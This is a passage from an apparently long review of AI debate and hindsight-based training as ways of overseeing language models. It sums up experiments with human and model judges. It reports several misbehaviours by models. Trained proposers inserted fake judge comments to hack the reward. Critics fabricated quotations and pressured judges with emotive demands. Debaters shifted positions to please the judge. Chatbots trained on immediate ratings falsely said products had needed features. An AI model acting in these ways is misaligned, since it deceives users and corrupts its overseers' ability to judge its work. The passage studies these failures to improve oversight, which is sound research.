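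Participants first said which general belief they held, then chose between the specific statements. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn. Others questioned a single Claude consultant. The models had no hidden text to quote from, and the participants agreed not to look anything up. Afterward, all participants chose between the statements again.

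Among the 92 people who read a debate on their question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 changing to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

This is good evidence that the debates moved people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point gap between the final scores could be chance in groups of this size. The groups also differed in that people in consultancy took part in a conversation, while people in the debate group only read one. 57.6% isn't a high score on a question with two possible answers. People who started with the false general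 belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's minds about related questions. Another 89 people answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who read the debate about flights in the 1970s might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic aircraft or a test flight.

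Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Because the questions were different, the researchers compared the second figure with guessing. The corrected p-value was 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%. They suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people who faced the same question twice. But the interval for the difference between these two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the benefit carried over.

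### Juries

Voudouris has proposed juries as a partial protection against judges' errors, and Carro and colleagues tried several kinds. After the experiment, they put people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains had a corrected p-value of .028.

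Nearly all of this improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. In a largely overlapping pool of participants, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added about one point. Weighting votes by confidence added another three points, or two more correct groups out of 72, which is too few to recommend one voting method over another. Confidence did carry some information, since people in the same pool who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

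Another 127 people read the debate and then discussed it in real groups of two to four, in a chat that lasted up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, although this gain wasn't statistically significant. After the discussion it was 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, each participant talked with two language models that argued for opposite statements, and this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

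In these tests, small juries judged debates that nobody had designed to fool them, so the results don't show how well a jury would judge a debater who had learned which mistakes its members share.

### The same debates before model judges

Companies would like language models to do much of the judging, so Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight of them, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models were correct about 80% of the time before reading a debate. After reading one, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

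Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The judges here were small open models that probably knew most of the facts already, so the honest debater could add little, while the dishonest one had many chances to talk them out of correct answers. The judges may also have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

Experiments with panels of models suggest that deliberation can make a jury less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. (The figures are so low because the researchers had told some copies to start from a false belief.) In these panels, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. But panels of seven judges that varied in both model and assigned personality improved from 58.3%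 to 64.3% through discussion.

### Rhetoric

In all these experiments, one side was honest and the other wasn't, but the researchers told neither side to exploit a particular human bias. Liu and colleagues, who found the 8.6-point shift towards the side using rhetoric, did tell one side to do this.

Researchers built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Four debates used no special technique. In each of the others, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story, and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit.

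| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring on information given early | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Technical or legal jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, so the study doesn't show which ones work. Their combined effect was significant, but the estimate pools honest and dishonest debaters, so it doesn't show whether the techniques helped both equally.

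The 8.6-point effect is probably larger than rhetoric of this kind would usually have, because Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Training would select debaters' arguments in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever wins, and debaters might learn techniques that work better on people than these did. The experiment doesn't show whether they would, since Liu and colleagues told the models rewriting the debates which techniques to use.

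Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a technique. Those who could were less likely to vote for that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else). Warning judges about the technique might therefore help, although people who notice it may be more careful readers in general.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each order was used for only two stories, with no story used in both, so the stories where the honest side spoke first may just have been easier to judge. If each order had about the same number of judgments, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, little better than guessing.

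### How the results fit together

Most of these results are compatible because the experiments compare different things. The studies led by Michael, Rahman and Carro tested whether people do better with a debate than with a single adviser, or better than they did before the debate. Liu and colleagues compared one debate with another. An opponent can expose many false claims and still lose some debates to a better speaker.

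Suppose debate brings judges to 70% accuracy on some set of questions, and rhetoric moves verdicts by 8.6 points whichever side uses it. Accuracy would fall to about 61% if only dishonest debaters used it and rise to about 79% if only honest ones did. If both did, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues never had both sides use a technique in the same debate. Honest debaters would also have to be willing and able to use the same techniques.

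The large differences in accuracy, from 84% down to about 52%, are harder to explain. Michael and colleagues' judges had verified quotations, could question the debaters, chose when to stop, and learned the right answer after each debate, which let them improve with practice. Liu and colleagues' judges had a short practice round and then read one fixed transcript for the main debate, where they could not question the debaters, choose when to stop, or learn the right answer afterward. Their debaters were told to stick to the facts of the story, but the judges had no highlighted quotations to rely on. The questions and debaters also differed, so nobody can tell from these studies how much each feature contributes.

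Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might not help, because better judges may simply be more likely to focus on it. But the result fits with the success of verified quotations, which also give judges something firmer to rely on than a debater's word.

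### Whether a verdict reflects a considered judgement

People need time, relevant information and counter-arguments to decide whether they endorse an answer on reflection. Debate provides the information and counter-arguments, but these experiments usually recorded the verdict within minutes of the last argument. For a question like the one about the loan, the known answer is a reasonable proxy for what a person would think later, since anyone who understands the $900 fee should reach it. But a correct verdict doesn't show that the judge understood the fee or would give the same answer a week later.

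Carro and colleagues' test with related questions came closest to measuring understanding. Its inconclusive result matters because someone who had really learned that airlines once flew supersonic passenger aircraft should also do better on a related question. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the right answer at the end, so asking them the same question again later would mostly test their memory.

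Researchers also cannot use confidence as a sign that a judgement is settled. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy stayed about the same. People may well feel that they have thought a question through when they have only heard one side of it at length.

### Questions without a known answer

Judges can't be scored on accuracy when a question has no agreed correct answer, such as whether to lend money to a brother. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results may not hold for people.

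The researchers asked each model for its own view on each question several times, in different words, and dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently. They then described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's view and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would presumably favour. They switched much less when they were told nothing about the judge.

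Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' views. It did not play the character the researchers had described, and in repeated debates on the same question it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. When another model compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

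A debate is least likely to change a judge's mind if the debaters are trying to please the judge. A model that knows how fond the borrower is of the brother may choose to argue for the loan. In this study, the other debater then had to argue against it. If both could choose freely, both might argue for the loan, and the borrower would never hear the case for keeping the savings.

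## Training models by debate

Debate training uses the judge's verdicts to update the debaters, making them more likely to repeat whatever wins. The model should learn to give correct answers or to please the judge, depending on which wins.

### From a verdict to a reward

Most recent experiments use a simpler game than the one Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. A proposer answers a question, and a critic comments on the answer. The same policy plays both roles, with different instructions for each. A second model acts as judge, and its weights stay fixed during training. The judge is usually weaker than the policy, to imitate a future in which people or older models supervise stronger models.

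Suppose the proposer tells the borrower to repay the loan early and save $600, and the critic points to the $900 fee in clause 9. The developer runs the judge eight times, and it sides with the proposer twice, so the proposer's reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic gets 0.75. The developer also has the proposer answer the same question several times. If its other answers earned more, training makes this one less likely.

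After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, because its only job is to make the proposer's reward more accurate.

People are too slow to judge these debates. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes training that used 512 debates per step, so a run of 100 steps needed 51,200. The human judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes per session. At that rate, judging one run would take one person about 9,400 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Generating the debates and training on them cost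 Wells and colleagues about $250.

Longer tasks make this worse, since a model working on its own may produce millions of tokens in a single attempt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging the answers. Developers can also train the judge on a small set of human verdicts, but success then depends on how well the judge handles debates unlike the ones people judged.

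### When a critic helps a model judge

A developer would want to know whether debate makes a judge's verdicts more accurate before training on them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models to judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Whether it also beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the task.

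A consultant who must argue for a wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat, so the researchers also let the consultant, or one of the debaters, choose its own answer. The judge was then less likely to endorse wrong answers after a debate than after a consultancy. In training, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* investigated when a critic helps. The proposer wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the judge could see the problem and the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

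The study scores judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all of them. The judge is right 60% of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones, which averages to a macro-F1 of 0.375. The table shows how many points the critic added, and how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

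| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

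The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two results could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the bottom two pairs, the critic had almost no such advantage. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pair, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help. The judge also had to check the critic's objection, but in the bottom two pairs it often just summarised the objection instead of checking it.

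Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers, while wrongly rejecting about as many correct ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further exchanges made no measurable difference.

The study covered only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it doesn't show which condition matters more. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote their report as *When does debate help a weak judge?* and added mathematics problems. They now say that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of ability. The original programming results fit this, because the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems alone, while the other two could solve 59% and 52%. The critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win, so these experiments don't show what happens when a critic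 is rewarded for attacking.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt to train debaters against copies of themselves, which didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in accuracy. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment with people, only the debaters could read the stories. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, argued for assigned answers. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

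At each turn, the researchers had one debater write two alternative speeches, played out the rest of the debate after each, and recorded the judge's confidence in that debater's side. They then trained on the pairs with a modified form of DPO. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better, but their version also used the size of the difference:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (confidence 1 − confidence 2)))

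If the first speech led to 70% confidence and the second to 60%, the target was about 67%, so training favoured the first speech only moderately.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, but the test set had only 433 questions, and four points is about 17 of them. They must therefore have calculated the p-value from several debates per question. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no clear improvement.

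After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants became more repetitive. When the researchers replaced the judge with GPT-4o, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had, but its ranking of the consultants matched much less closely. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked specifically on the original judge.

It is less clear that the debaters had learned to refute each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments to the judge:

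| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounted for seven of the nine points separating the first and last rows, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. Debates with one turn each, where neither side could reply, also did as well as debates with two turns each.

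The policy in this experiment could not learn which answers were true, because it had to argue for the answer the researchers assigned. A company would want to know whether a model that chooses its own answers gets better at choosing true ones.

### Picking winners from a large pool

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tested debate rules by selecting from a pool of answers instead of training the model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. After reading each exchange, a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

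The researchers could then make the proposer, the critic or both more competitive. A stronger critic picks the most damaging of several criticisms, and a stronger proposer picks the solution that does best after criticism. Even this setup took more than 50,000 model calls and about $500 per question, and the main results come from only 28 questions.

Without a critic, picking the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on logic puzzles, but on programming problems the chosen solutions became less accurate as the judge's ratings rose. Adding a critic largely fixed this. Letting the proposer reply helped further on programming and logic but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

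Making the critic more competitive barely improved accuracy overall. Even unselected criticisms help when there are many of them, possibly because averaging the judge's scores over several criticisms gives a steadier estimate of each solution, as a later comment on the post suggests.

One of the researchers' examples shows that selecting criticisms by their effect on the judge can favour one that contains an error. A program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a branching network. In one test case, a walker starts at a central point with one neighbour on each side. The program's formula gives six moves. A weak criticism also calculated six and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger criticism said that the right number was four, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct number is five,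 so the stronger criticism was right that the program was wrong, but its own answer was wrong too.

The correct average is five moves. The first move reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and the walker then needs three more on average to reach the other side. The stronger criticism led to the right verdict, that the program was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong. The post presents the criticism as a successful counterexample.

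Wells and colleagues point out that selection can find only what the model already writes fairly often, while reinforcement learning can gradually teach it tricks it would almost never have tried at first. Arcadia Alignment warns that selecting answers separately for each question also can't show whether a model would learn a single trick that fools the judge on every question.

### Better answers, worse verdicts

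Wells and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics and let the proposer choose its own answer. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They compared debate with training the proposer on the judge's scores without a critic, and with training it on rewards from an answer key.

Accuracy rose under every method. With the small judge, debate did better than having no critic and worse than using the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. But in the longer form of debate, where the critic also had the last word, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps, with the judge increasingly rejecting correct answers.

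The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. In some debates, it first agreed that the proposal looked correct and then used its final turn to declare it wrong, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic no reward for admitting that an answer was right and always let it speak last.

The proposer could still improve because training compares its answers to the same question with one another. Suppose four of its eight answers are correct, and the judge has come to reject most answers, accepting correct ones 20% of the time and incorrect ones 5%. The average reward is 0.125. Correct answers earn 0.075 more than that on average and incorrect ones 0.075 less, so training still favours correct answers. Learning would stop only if the judge rejected both kinds equally often, and training would favour incorrect answers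 if the judge rejected correct ones more often.

The evidence is preliminary. The plotted results come from one run of each method, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate instructions than into those for the version without a critic. They also hadn't tested whether an untrained critic would have done as well.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

The most thorough test so far is Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The questions resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and were split evenly between training and testing. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them alone. The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first but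 soon overtook the judge.

Both debaters could reason privately at length before writing. The proposer then wrote a full solution, and the critic wrote a reply. The reply had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The judge saw the solution and the reply but not the private reasoning, and voted eight times.

Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where the reward came directly from the key. They trained the model three times with no critic and four times with debate.

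Without a critic, the model soon exploited the judge. It inserted comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic, for example confirming that the answer was correct. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward kept rising while accuracy on the test questions fell, the same over-optimisation that occurs with reward models.

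Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. For example, if 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 incorrect ones, the coefficient is 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 correct answers and 22 incorrect ones, the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, but the coefficient drops to 0.24. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

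The highest accuracy on the test questions was:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Switching from the judge alone to the answer key gained 4.7 points, and debate gained 2.1. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the gap that debate recovered:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 = 45%

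This percentage is much less certain than the ranking of the three methods, because it is one small difference divided by another. The 95% interval for debate's peak goes down to 73.7%, and at that value, with the other two figures unchanged, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The answer-key result also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics are overconfident, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

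### Why stability matters more than the peak

Finding all three peaks required an answer key to measure accuracy during each run and identify its highest point. A company training a model to advise on loan contracts wouldn't have a key. It would see only the judge's reward, which was still rising in the runs without a critic after accuracy had started to fall. The company would probably train too long and release a model with accuracy well below its 72.6% peak.

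Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so the company could stop at almost any later point and get a similar model. This is worth more than two extra points of accuracy at a peak that nobody could locate. However, debate reached its peak more slowly, so it needs more training. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a quarter, and only half of the training examples improved the proposer's solutions.

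The stability also depended partly on the answer key. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers could see the collapse because they had the key. A company without one might notice the critic winning suspiciously often, but it would find it harder to tell whether a limit fixed the problem or only hid it.

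Debate also held up in two harder tests. In one, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the proposer answer the critic then nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. The normal judge hadn't benefited from this extra turn, which fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rebuttals add little when a judge can check for itself.

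In the other test, they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. A model that had acquired a hidden aim during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one given a bad instruction.

### Why one judge gave way and the other held up

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash |
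| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Competition problems that the policy could mostly solve already | Harder problems, about a third of which the policy got wrong at first |
| Critic's limit per turn | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Who spoke last | The critic | The critic, in the main experiment |
| Judge during training | Rejected more and more correct answers | Stayed fairly accurate |

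Wells and colleagues blamed their judge's failure on rules that let the critic always gain by attacking and always have the last word. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had the same rules, and its judge did not fail, so those rules can't be enough to make a judge fail.

The word limit is a more likely explanation. When Kenton and colleagues removed it, their critic also took over, and even with a 150-word limit the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A short reply has room for one objection, which the judge can check, but little room to keep repeating that the answer is wrong. The judge's strength probably matters too. When Wells and colleagues used the debaters' own model as judge, the same problem appeared more slowly and was less severe.

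Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the questions. When the proposer is already right most of the time, the critic has few real errors to find and may gain more from inventing false ones. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The difference between the critics was also a matter of degree. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. Its critiques raised trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they included demands in bold type and capitals that the judge reject the answer. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the proposer's solution.

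A word limit restrains this behaviour but may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. The critic can easily point out the fee in clause 9 in 50 words, but may need more to explain why a waiver in one document overrides a fee in another only for loans taken out before a certain date.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. It learned to judge the answers fairly accurately when asked for its own verdict, so it could recognise many errors that it couldn't convince the judge were errors.

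The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment got nearly all of the benefit from an untrained critic, while Kenton and colleagues report that in their early experiments, fixed critics did no better than no critic. One possible reason is that choosing the best of ten answers puts little pressure on the critic. Over a full training run, the proposer has time to learn which flaws a fixed critic misses, just as it does with a fixed judge.

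None of these experiments used the more elaborate rules that come with theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with prover–estimator debate on long reading tasks. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### What an answer key leaves out

Researchers tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and reading because they could look up the right answers. These experiments therefore test whether debate produces correct answers, and some check only the final answer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a proposer that reached the right number through faulty reasoning would still count as accurate. Finding a mistake in the reasoning also wasn't enough for the judge, which had to decide whether the final answer was correct and might have to solve the problem itself, the work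 debate is supposed to save.

The experiments also don't test whether people would endorse the answers on reflection. Some questions have no answer key, such as whether to lend the brother money for his café. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model judge may find it much harder on such questions to tell persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound ones. It is also harder for a developer to notice when training on them has gone wrong.

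Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models on such questions and using a more powerful model in place of the answer key. This would show whether the smaller judge had accepted arguments that the larger one rejects. But if both models consistently favour financial caution, training would teach the proposer to advise everyone against lending money to a brother, and the larger model would mark that advice as correct.

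## Testing answers against people's later judgement

Researchers can test whether people endorse an answer on reflection even when the question has no answer key. They ask people to rate the answer, then ask them to rate it again after they have had more time, new information or experience of the consequences.

### Rating the same answer twice

Suppose a model advises 100 borrowers to repay their loans early. All of them do, and 90 approve of the answer that day. A month later, a $900 fee for early repayment appears on their statements, and only 30 still approve. The fee may not explain the whole drop, because people also change their ratings for no clear reason, as some did within three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

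A control group would separate the two effects. Another 100 borrowers receive answer A and wait a month, but they haven't repaid yet and know nothing about the fee. If their approval falls from 90 to 82, the fee accounts for the rest of the drop in the group that paid:

effect of the fee = (90 − 30) − (90 − 82) = 52 points

The researchers could also show clause 9 to some borrowers who haven't paid anything. If approval in that group also fell to about 30, a developer could get the same correction more quickly by giving raters the contract, without anyone having to pay $900.

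The 30 borrowers who still approve aren't necessarily mistaken. Some may know they lost $300 overall and think that a fair price for being rid of the debt. Others may not have looked at their statements. Before treating continued approval as a considered judgement, the researchers therefore need to ask whether borrowers noticed the fee. They should also hide the first ratings, since Wu's choice-blindness experiments showed that people readily defend choices they never made.

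### Training on simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposed simulating the consequences of an answer, because a company can't charge thousands of people a fee just to find out how they feel about it afterwards.

They define the user's utility as the value of everything that happens to the user after the conversation, up to some step N:

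U = r(0) + γ × r(1) + γ² × r(2) + … + γᴺ × r(N)

Here r(t) is how good step t is for the user, given the user's own preferences, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Two estimates of this utility matter for training:

- foresight value: the utility the user expects, given what they believe at the end of the conversation
- hindsight value: the utility that a separate model of the world predicts

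Raters in ordinary RLHF can judge an answer only by its foresight value, the benefit they expect from it, and the chatbot can raise that value by making them too optimistic. For example, a borrower who believes answer A expects to gain $600, but a simulator with access to clause 9 predicts a loss of $300, no matter how optimistic the answer was.

The simulator predicts the consequences of what the user did without access to what the chatbot wrote. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot therefore has no incentive to distort the prediction, even if the simulator is inaccurate. This is right about persuasion, because the chatbot's words can't change the prediction. But a simulator that always left out early-repayment fees would make answer A look good, and training would reinforce that answer. The rater also remembers the conversation when judging the outcome, so pleasant prose may still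 influence the rating.

Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a rater misses by looking only N steps ahead. The missing steps can change the difference in utility between two policies by at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and r varies by at most 1, this limit is 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.05 for N = 50. A short simulation would include the fee, which appears almost at once. But the brother's café might take years to fail, and the simulation would end before then.

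### What the simulated customers showed

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer chose among three options. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about the features and sometimes the price. Every customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and some also wanted the lowest price.

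The researchers measured true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

In one example, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Buying C would score 1 and buying A would score 0.77. Television B cost $1,010, and its listing didn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

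The training used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of people. It played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two shops' chatbots had given better service, making 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. It chose straight after the conversations for ordinary RLHF, but for RLHS it chose after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement, a setup Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight.

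The table gives the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, a small chatbot. Ratings and utility are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet their ratings were nearly perfect. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. The same thing happened in the restaurant and course settings, where the researchers used Llama 3 8B. Hindsight raised utility in those settings too.

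The simulator didn't have to be very good, since utility still reached 0.12 when the 7-billion-weight chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes for reinforcement learning. Some of the honesty also carried over to other tasks. After Llama 3 8B was trained only on shopping, its average accuracy on one set of tests for made-up information rose from 44% to 50% with hindsight ratings and fell to 43% with immediate ratings.

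Partial hindsight, in which people learn only about the option they chose, can leave them satisfied with bad advice. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. A customer who learns only that A has adjustable racks will be satisfied. Similarly, a borrower advised not to repay early may never learn that the lender would have waived the fee on request. Showing raters the facts about every option solves this problem, but outside a simulation people rarely find out about the options they turned down.

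### What people did in the same shop

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Half used a version of Llama 3 8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each person had a shopping task with a set requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service, and the buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

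| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

First ratings alone gave no reason to prefer either chatbot, but the second ratings, utility and regret rates all clearly favoured the one trained with hindsight. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

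This is good evidence that real people revise their approval when they learn that a chatbot misled them. It's weaker evidence about reflection. The whole session typically took less than five minutes, and the experience was closer to reading clause 9 than to living with a decision for a month. Participants were also shopping for an imaginary product to meet somebody else's requirement, and the fact they learned before the second rating was the one the hindsight training had used.

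The results for restaurants and courses come entirely from simulated customers. To check that the simulation was realistic, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios, and the model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten. But a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in 20. The scenarios also had a clear right answer, so success at predicting how people feel about a television without 8K may not extend to predicting how the borrower will feel about having refused a brother.

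### Approval in real conversations

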